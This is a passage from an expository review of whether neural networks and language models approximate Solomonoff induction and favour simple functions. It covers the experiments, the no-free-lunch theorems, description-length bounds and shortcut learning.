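Zenil and colleagues object that the loss used in training contains no term for the length of a program. As in the formula for prequential codes, the expected loss is the entropy of the data plus the model's divergence from their distribution, P. The entropy is fixed, so the best possible model reproduces P exactly. More computation brings a model closer to P, but not to M unless P already resembles M. If developers filter or reweight the data, the target becomes the resulting distribution. Zenil and colleagues accept that a transformer could learn something like Solomonoff induction, but argue that low loss alone gives no reason to expect it.

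This way of splitting the loss is standard, and defenders of the comparison with Solomonoff induction accept it too. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind, bases its case for the comparison on what P contains. If the data come from picking a source at random and then drawing a sequence from it, the best predictor starts with the probabilities of the sources and updates them on the text so far, as Solomonoff induction does with programs.

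The starting weights are the programs' frequencies in the training data. If a training set had one sequence from program A for every two from B and eight from C, a perfect learner would give the third symbol a probability of 10/11 of being 1, although A is the shortest program. The disagreement is therefore about whether simple sources are common enough in web text to approximate the weights of the universal prior. The review describes pretraining on diverse data as a heavily biased approximation to a universal distribution, but it gives no measurement of the weights.

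Models trained only on text can compress other kinds of data, which has been offered as indirect evidence that they approximate Solomonoff induction. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, compressed image patches to 48.0% of their size, against 61.7% for the image format PNG, and speech recordings to 21.0%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the size of the model. They show that a model can adapt to unfamiliar data, but a model can compress images by exploiting the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which does not require anything like a search through programs.

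Zenil and colleagues also ran a small experiment that suggests program-length weights matter less than one might expect. They took 48 binary sequences from a collection of 11,250 short rules, and the task was to predict the next 64 bits of each sequence from its first 16. Weighting the compatible rules by program length gave 65.4% accuracy, while weighting them equally gave 74.8%. A small transformer trained on the 16 bits alone scored 54.4%, close to chance, but a result from so little training data is not evidence about large language models.

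### Networks trained on random programs

If the data determine what a network approximates, suitable data could lead it to approximate Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network with a built-in memory, on the outputs of random programs. Some programs run for ever, which makes exact sampling from M impossible, so they limited program length, running time and output length. They prove that the sampled distribution approaches M as these limits grow. A network that fitted the samples perfectly would therefore approach Solomonoff induction, but this requires unlimited data, enough capacity and a training method that finds the right weights. They call the assumptions about the network unrealistic.

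Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the researchers drew programs from a simple statistical model of program text, which raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They prove that almost any such change leaves the distribution universal, because it amounts to choosing another reference machine. This guarantee applies in the limit. Which sequences count as simple for the finished network still depends on how the researchers sampled the programs.

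Larger networks predicted better, and what they learned carried over to other tasks, such as modular arithmetic. M is uncomputable, so, as Ozelim and Zenil point out, the researchers could compare the networks only with a loose upper bound on the ideal loss.

An exact comparison is possible for a narrower kind of data, sequences in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, because context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for them. Large transformers and LSTMs trained on such sequences matched it almost perfectly up to the training length of 256 symbols. At 1,024 symbols the LSTMs got somewhat worse and the transformers failed badly, while context tree weighting was unaffected. A network can therefore match a Bayesian predictor on the kind of data it has seen without having learned a general method.

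A nearly perfect fit can also hide large errors. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected loss on data from the universal mixture is within η bits of the minimum. They prove that its total squared error on a source μ can reach the order of

$$K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

and that this happens for infinitely many sources. The construction is easy to follow. Copy the ideal predictor everywhere except after one rare opening, where the copy guesses 50/50 for the next N symbols. If the opening has probability q under the mixture, the change adds at most qN bits to the loss. With q = 2⁻³⁰ and η = 0.001, N can be more than a million. Anyone whose data always start with that opening gets a million coin flips from a predictor that is almost perfect on average.

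The extra error is much smaller on average than in the worst case, and is only proportional to η when sources are drawn with their prior weights. If a new set of tasks gives each source at most C times its training weight, the total error is at most of the order of log C + Cη. Li and Teng take this as a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks.

Their result also affects a formula in the DeepMind review, which splits a model's loss into the entropy of the source, the extra loss from starting from M instead of the true source, and the gap between M and the model. The review averages that gap over sequences drawn from M. A user with data from one source needs the average over sequences from that source, and the rare-opening example shows how different the two averages can be.

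### Text-trained models on program outputs

A language model trained on ordinary text was not trained to approximate M, so its predictions for program outputs test the claim about finished models more directly. In a one-week project, a theoretical computer scientist tested GPT-2 models of several sizes on 10,000 binary strings generated by random programs. The input separated the bits with commas, and the test used only the models' probabilities for 0 and 1.

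All the GPT-2 models predicted the strings far better than Markov-type models fitted to another 10,000 samples. A transformer trained on such strings did best by a small margin, with only about a tenth of the training that Grau-Moya and colleagues used. Larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better than smaller ones, although they had a slight advantage on long strings. If learning to predict text brought a model steadily closer to M, size should have helped more. A transformer can also beat the Markov models without finding programs, because looping programs print long repeats that it can copy.

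Zenil and colleagues report a larger set of measurements from a companion study of 26 open-weight models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The sequences use the digits 0, 1 and 2. The reference is a list of 177,591 generators: constants, repeating blocks of up to five digits, and rules that compute each digit from the last one or two. Each generator has a description length L, from 3.58 bits for a constant to 20.43 bits for the longest rules, and a weight of 2^−L.

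The main test uses a bound that holds for all such mixtures. If a mixture gives a predictor weight w, its total loss on any sequence exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. The test compared language models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each digit from how often the digits have occurred so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 can lose at most 3.32 bits more than the code does. After 24 digits, every language model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. Its loss there was higher than the code's by 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst.

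However, a model that exceeds 3.32 bits is not necessarily far from Solomonoff induction, because that limit follows from the weight of 0.10 that the researchers chose. In M, the code's weight depends on the length of the shortest program for it. If that program took 50 bits, Solomonoff induction could trail the code by about 50 bits.

Longer sequences are more informative, because a true mixture's deficit must stop growing. The deficits of three models did level off, at about 7 to 13 bits over 256 digits. Those of three others kept growing, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 with each doubling of the length. No finite test can rule out that these would level off later.

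Zenil and colleagues also tested whether any weighted mixture of the 177,591 generators could produce the models' predictions. In 80 of 91 cases no mixture could, and in the other 11 the measurements were too noisy to tell. This is weak evidence about whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction, which would also fail the test because M includes programs that are not among the generators.

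Model size had no clear effect. On a measure where 0 means that losses follow description length as the reference mixture's do and 1 means that they do not depend on it, Qwen3.5 models fell from 1.42 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.08 at 27 billion, while Gemma models rose from 0.70 at 2 billion to 1.63 at 31 billion. Putting a space after each digit removed most of the Qwen trend. The test also discards any probability that a model gives to tokens other than the three digits, up to 83% for one model.

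*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) includes a test with much longer contexts. One of its sequences, Rudin–Shapiro, has a very short rule. Each symbol is 1 if 11 occurs an odd number of times in the binary form of its position, and 0 otherwise. The sequence starts 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. Statistics of pairs of symbols cannot predict it, yet a model's loss fell from one bit per symbol, the same as random guessing, to 0.04 bits after a million symbols.

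That is impressive, but the model may not have found the rule. The sequence contains only 792 different blocks of 100 symbols, so the model could also predict well by finding an earlier match and copying what followed. A program for the rule takes perhaps a few hundred bits, and Solomonoff induction would lose no more than that over the entire sequence. At 0.04 bits per symbol, the model would lose 40,000 bits over the next million symbols.

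### Simpler rules within a prompt

The claim about prompts has the best experimental support, at least for small networks. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained transformers on sequences from random order-1 Markov chains, where each symbol depends on the one before it, and order-3 chains, where it depends on the previous three. Any order-1 chain is a special case of an order-3 chain, so a transformer that always used order-3 statistics would not be wrong about either.

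The trained transformers did not do this. They predicted a new order-1 sequence from counts of what had followed the current symbol, and used the last three symbols when the sequence was order-3. The same behaviour appeared with linear regression and with simple artificial grammars.

Bayesian reasoning explains why, without assuming a built-in preference for simplicity. Suppose a sequence has 270 symbols drawn from an alphabet of three. An order-1 model has three contexts, each occurring about 90 times, and an order-3 model has 27 contexts, each occurring about ten times. Estimating the probabilities for a context that occurs n times adds roughly log₂ n bits of loss, which totals about 19 bits for order 1 and 90 for order 3. If the data come from an order-1 chain, both models end up with the same predictions, so the Bayesian evidence is about 2⁷⁰ times greater for order 1.

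The two kinds of chain were equally common during training, so the preference came from this calculation and not from a prior like 2 to the power minus the length. The result shows that next-token training can produce a learner that penalises unnecessary complexity, but not that the learner ranks rules by the length of their programs. The transformers were also trained on exactly the two kinds of rule they had to choose between.

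Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which had no such practice. The prompt contained strings of bits with answers that fitted both copying the first bit and taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth. GPT-4 consistently followed the copying rule. Copying is both simpler and far more common in text, so this test, like the GPT-3 experiment with number sequences, cannot separate simplicity from familiarity.

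Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), whose work Deora and colleagues summarise, connect learning within a prompt to prequential coding. A model's losses on the successive tokens of a prompt add up to a prequential code length, except that the model learns from earlier tokens by reading them rather than by training on them. Pretraining minimises these sums over an enormous number of texts, so it favours ways of learning that predict well after few examples. This penalises rules that are slow to learn as well as rules that fit badly. The rules a transformer learns fastest need not be the ones with the shortest programs, as the digits of pi illustrate.

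Large models do not behave like consistent Bayesian learners either. Suppose a Bayesian predictor has seen 70 heads in 100 tosses and gives heads a probability of about 0.7. If it generates further tosses from its own predictions and updates on them, its probability will change, but the average over many runs will stay the same. The DeepMind review cites work by Falck and colleagues, who found systematic violations of this property in leading language models. The review defends its theory on the grounds that it predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained model.

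Ozelim and Zenil found another sign of inconsistency in their task with hidden programs, where examples arrive one at a time and contain no errors. Their exact short-program predictor gained a correct answer 406 times and lost one 46 times. The losses happened only after the first or second example, and the predictor always recovered. The language models gained 13,702 correct answers and lost 6,545. After eight examples, they were wrong on 24% of the tasks they had solved earlier.

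A Bayesian learner with a different prior could also drop correct answers while rival rules still fit the examples, so these counts don't exclude every Bayesian account. Part of the instability comes from post-training. Over 120 tasks, the base version of Ministral-3-14B lost a correct answer 9 times, the instruction-tuned version 39 times and the reasoning version 54 times.

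## Whether a preference for simplicity explains generalisation

If networks favour simple functions and real problems have simple solutions, that could explain why networks predict well on new data. Goldblum and colleagues make this case in reply to a 1996 theorem by David Wolpert that seems to rule out any general-purpose learner.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert considered a learner's accuracy only on examples it has not seen. Every learner's accuracy on these is exactly one half when averaged over every possible way of labelling the examples yes or no. A method that beats guessing on some labellings must therefore do worse than guessing on others.

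Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version of this by counting. In their example, an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. We observe that it leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and must guess its value at 0. About 288 quintillion functions agree with the observations, and each of the 19 possible answers is correct for exactly one nineteenth of them. Most people would answer 0, because they think of the function x. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken as a remainder after division by 19, fits the observations equally well and gives 9.

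Experience with earlier problems does not help, because the same counting applies to lists of problems. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a random function. On each of three days, only those that answer that day's question correctly survive. On the fourth day, one survivor in 19 answers a new question correctly, the rate expected by chance.

All this assumes that every labelling is equally likely. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the assumption is odd, because someone who held it and had seen a million 1s in a row would still have to give the next symbol an even chance of being 0.

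### The argument in three premises

Their explanation of why learning works in practice comes down to this:

1. Real data have low Kolmogorov complexity compared with almost all possible data.
2. Neural networks prefer functions and sequences of low complexity.
3. What is simple for a network is also what is simple in real data.

If all three are true, one kind of network can generalise in many fields without a special design for each. The argument depends heavily on the third premise, because a network might prefer functions that are simple by one standard while the data are simple by another. The first two premises would then give no reason to expect good predictions.

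### Random labels and short classifiers

Goldblum and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own, which brings in complexity directly. Suppose that n examples have uniformly random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

$$\text{loss}(p)\ge \log_2 C-\frac{K(p)+2\log_2 K(p)+\log_2\frac1\delta+c}{n}$$

where the loss is the average number of bits that p needs to encode each label, and c is a constant.

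The proof compares the length of one description of the labels with a lower bound on the length of any description. The classifier, followed by the arithmetic code for the labels under it, describes the labels to anyone who has the inputs. This takes K(p) bits, a small addition to mark where the classifier ends, and n times the loss. There are Cⁿ labelings and only enough short descriptions for a small fraction of them, so with probability at least 1 − δ the labels have no description much shorter than n log₂ C − log₂(1/δ) bits. The description using the classifier must therefore be at least about this long, and dividing by n gives the theorem.

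With ten classes, guessing uniformly takes 3.32 bits per label. If the labels are random, a classifier of 8,000 bits needs at least 3.16 bits per label on 50,000 examples and at least 3.31 on a million, for δ = 0.01 and ignoring the constant.

Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one covers the classifier's training examples. A long classifier can still memorise them, as Zhang and colleagues' network did. But the theorem implies that a short classifier can do well on a large dataset only if the labels are compressible, so it matters whether real labels are compressible.

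### How compressible real data are

To test the first premise, Goldblum and colleagues compressed two datasets with bzip2 and included the size of the decompression program in the totals. Amazon Review Full, a collection of product reviews, took 393.2 megabytes in its original order and 836.7 megabytes after random shuffling. LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, took 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. Shuffling keeps the frequency of each symbol but destroys the order, so the original order made the compressed reviews about half as large but the compressed recordings only 14% smaller.

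If the reviews were uniformly random data, the probability of compressing them this far would be below 10 to the power −1,292,913,987. This rules out only uniform randomness, which nobody proposes as a description of the reviews. By the counting argument for short descriptions, the same test would also reject uniform randomness for data that are almost entirely noise.

A more serious gap is that these figures describe inputs, while the no-free-lunch theorems are about labels. The photographs that Zhang and colleagues labelled at random were ordinary, compressible pictures, but there was no relationship between picture and label to learn.

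Goldblum and colleagues' better evidence therefore comes from compressing labels. They trained small networks in random subspaces and added up the lengths of the compressed network, the decoding program and the labels encoded using the network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the total was well below the number of bits needed to send the labels directly. They had first balanced the classes in the tabular datasets, so that a network could not save bits just by favouring the most common class.

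They concede that nobody can prove what real datasets in general are like. Published datasets are also a biased sample, because people tend to publish those whose labels they expect to be predictable.

### Image networks on tables

To study the match between networks and data, Goldblum and colleagues deliberately used an unsuitable network. A convolutional network detects the same local patterns all over a picture, which suits pictures whose neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers turned each row of tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into a one-channel picture, with one pixel for each feature and zeros to fill the gaps, so neighbouring pixels had no particular relation to each other.

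They trained a nine-layer image network on these pictures, compressed it, and used its compressed length to compute an upper bound on its error. The bounds were close to the measured test errors. Nobody had designed this code for tables, so the result is evidence that one general-purpose code can suit unrelated kinds of data.

An upper bound close to the test error is evidence about the gap between training and test error, but it doesn't show that the model predicts better than other methods would. On tabular data, ordinary neural networks often have higher test error than decision trees.

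A second experiment mixed a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a large one, ViT-B/16, and penalised the weight on the large one. GoogLeNet was better on CIFAR-10 (93.8% correct against 72.0%) and ViT on the much larger ImageNet (81.1% against 69.8%). The mixture matched the better network on both, but scored below GoogLeNet on CIFAR-100 (72.0% against 75.2%). Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can work well on both small and large datasets. But they chose which network to treat as the simple one and fitted the mixing weight separately on each dataset, so the experiment is closer to a demonstration of automatic model selection than to an explanation of why either network generalises.

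The tanh networks described earlier give the best evidence that the preference itself causes good generalisation. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of that work, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) added a learner with no preference, which picks uniformly among the functions that fit the training examples. It did no better than chance on new inputs. They then discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. Error was lowest when the limit equalled the complexity of the target. Raising the limit further made the learner without a preference steadily worse, but hardly affected the network with the strong preference, which seldom chose complex functions anyway. These experiments used only functions of seven yes/no inputs, and averaged over every possible target, the learners would still perform equally well, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

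### Simple by which standard?

The obvious objection is that simplicity depends on the language, as the contrived languages described earlier show. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude more generally that, because any probability distribution defines a code, any preference counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. The second premise is therefore trivially true unless someone fixes the language independently.

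In classical theory, a learner restricted to a low-capacity class provably has a small generalisation gap. Newer explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that robustly ties this kind of simplicity to generalisation, and they think the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

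The bound based on description length is not the missing theorem, because it holds for any code fixed in advance, natural or not. On the numbers 0 to 18, with remainders taken after division by 19, there are 361 functions of the form ax + b and 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. A learner restricted to either list has the same guarantee against overfitting, so the guarantee gives no reason to choose one list over the other. If the true function is x, the first list contains it and the second usually cannot fit the training examples. The reverse holds if the true function is the cubic from before.

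Ebtekar and colleagues reply by giving up on absolute simplicity. They ask how short a predictor's description is for someone with a particular stock of information, which they call an information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* takes a long message to send to a stranger and three words to point out to someone who owns a copy. Let q stand for everything the observer can look up, and let M^q be Solomonoff's predictor running on a computer with access to q. They prove that for any data x and any rival predictor with code p,

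$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le MI^q(p:x)+c$$

L is the loss over the whole sequence, μ_p is the rival, and the term on the right is the number of bits p would save someone who already has q and wants to describe x. A rival that contains next year's sports results can achieve a much lower loss, but only because it contains them.

This is a good answer to the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary, since any language the observer actually has is part of q. It also explains the preference for x over the cubic. We could easily write a program that settles on x after the single observation that 4 goes to 4, but picking out the cubic in advance would mean building in information equivalent to all three observations. However, M^q is uncomputable, and the theorem compares predictors without guaranteeing that any of them predicts well. It gives a reason for the preference but doesn't show that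 trained networks have it. Ebtekar and colleagues offer what they call preliminary evidence that they do.

### Shortcuts

A preference for simple functions can also do harm. If most water birds in a set of photographs appear against water, a classifier can score well by recognising the background, but it will then fail on a duck in a field. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* treats it as a problem in two-part coding, where the best classifier minimises its own description length plus the cost of the labels. Here is the calculation with invented numbers for yes/no labels:

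| Classifier relies on | Description (bits) | Bits per label | Total, 1,000 labels | Total, 100,000 labels | Total, 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 200 | 0.6 | 800 | 60,200 | 600,200 |
| Shape of the bird | 5,000 | 0.2 | 5,200 | 25,000 | 205,000 |
| Shape and clues to where the picture was taken | 50,000 | 0.1 | 50,100 | 60,000 | 150,000 |

The preferred classifier uses the background up to 12,000 labels and the shape from there to 450,000. Beyond that, the most complex classifier is preferred, and it relies on details peculiar to the places in the training set. Only the shape classifier is reliable in new places. More data therefore first removes the reliance on background, but above 450,000 labels a smaller dataset would give a more robust classifier.

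The researchers tested this by training networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue. A watermark in the last column of pixels was more informative, but using it meant memorising many patterns. Across different settings, the dataset sizes at which the networks switched clues had a correlation of 0.976 with those predicted by the calculation. Larger sets of watermark patterns delayed the switch, as expected. The networks switched gradually, whereas the calculation predicts an abrupt change.

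The agreement is impressive, but the researchers used the subtraction method to estimate each clue's description length from how much data a network needs to learn that clue alone. "Simple" here therefore means quick for a network to learn, and the researchers used the speed of learning to predict what networks learn. The result supports a useful theory of which clue a network will rely on, but gives much weaker support for a link with the length of the shortest program.

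Goldblum and colleagues distinguish failures of this kind from those in the no-free-lunch theorems. A bound also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so a shortcut that fails on examples from elsewhere does not contradict it. But shortcuts do undermine the idea that the simplest classifier that fits the data is the one we want.

### Tasks that favour complex functions

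Even on data from the same source, some tasks go better with a weaker preference for simplicity. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with an adjustable activation function and tuned its shape so that small networks trained with it did well on held-out examples. They then gauged each trained network's complexity by measuring how much its output varies along straight lines between data points.

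Tuning the activation function barely helped with image classification. Starting from ReLU, the tuned curve ended up very like GeLU, a smooth variant that many networks already use. When the networks predicted the digit in the same images as a number rather than a class, the tuned curves did clearly better, and the more complex networks were more accurate.

On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and tuning the networks' activation functions closed the gap. A small change in a table's input, such as Saturday becoming Sunday, can make the right answer jump, and ReLU networks are slow to learn such jumps. The best level of complexity differed between datasets. On modular addition, tuned networks learned about ten times faster, and the long delay before generalisation, known as grokking, nearly vanished. A single activation function tuned on 22 arithmetic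 tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, against 19.9% for ReLU.

These were small networks, and a curve tuned to a task carries information about that task, so some of the gain may not come from added complexity. Teney and colleagues do not dispute Goldblum and colleagues' claim that the preference is useful on average. But they attribute the match with images to researchers spending years adjusting networks until they worked on images, and keeping ReLU as a result. On that account, the third premise holds partly because of human trial and error.

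A stronger preference for simplicity can help on some tests and a weaker one on others, even with the same set of pictures. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, and measured each model's preference by how strongly it responds to coarse features relative to fine detail. Models with a stronger preference did better on pictures from a different source, while those with a weaker one better resisted direct adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a model. The first result does not necessarily conflict with the work on shortcuts, because an unreliable clue need not be coarse.

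### Different models with the same test loss

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that explaining low loss on new data leaves out much of what people want explained about language models, because models with the same test loss can behave very differently.

In one experiment, a transformer was trained on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In these strings, the counts match and no a follows a b. A prompt such as abaa breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data, and how the model continues it doesn't affect the loss. The transformer still continued such prompts so that the counts matched 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Two further models, given extra training to encourage or discourage this, reached the same test loss but matched the counts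 at widely different rates.

Very improbable prompts raise the same problem as impossible ones. Reizinger and colleagues prove that for a model able to learn from examples in its prompt, there can be another model with an arbitrarily close loss that gives the wrong answer after a long enough prompt. As with Li and Teng's rare opening, a long, specific prompt is so improbable that errors there add almost nothing to the average loss.

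No generalisation bound, however tight, can explain the 43.7%, because all three models would satisfy it. The cause must be some preference among equally good models. It may be a preference for simplicity, since "the counts match" is a short rule, but the experiment did not measure the complexity of the alternatives.

### Why training would find a short description

A bound proves that a model has a short description but does not explain how training arrived at such a model. In the experiment with tables, the researchers confined the network to a subspace of at most 2,000 dimensions, so it could not have had a long description. The result shows that short classifiers for those tables exist and that training can find them when restricted in this way. It does not show that ordinary training, which can adjust every weight, would favour them.

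An ordinary network that fits noisy data exactly cannot have a short description. Suppose a source flips one yes/no label in ten at random. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a network with no training errors then has a generalisation gap of at least ten percentage points, however much data there is, because even the best classifier is wrong that often on new examples. The flips carry about 0.47 bits per label, so a network that reproduces 50,000 such labels contains at least about 23,000 bits. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of labels, so the bound for networks without training errors never drops below about 33%. Such a network may still predict nearly as well as possible, but a short total description would not be the reason.

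Several mechanisms could produce a preference for simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues credit the architecture more than the training method, because networks can generalise well even when trained without gradients. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that in a wide network, functions that a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible weights. A random search for weights that fit the data would therefore tend to find such functions. However, narrow networks are only related to short programs, not equivalent to them, and gradient descent is not a random search. Arthur Jacot has shown, under certain assumptions, that one measure of the size of a residual network's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It is not yet clear whether practical training methods keep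 that measure small.
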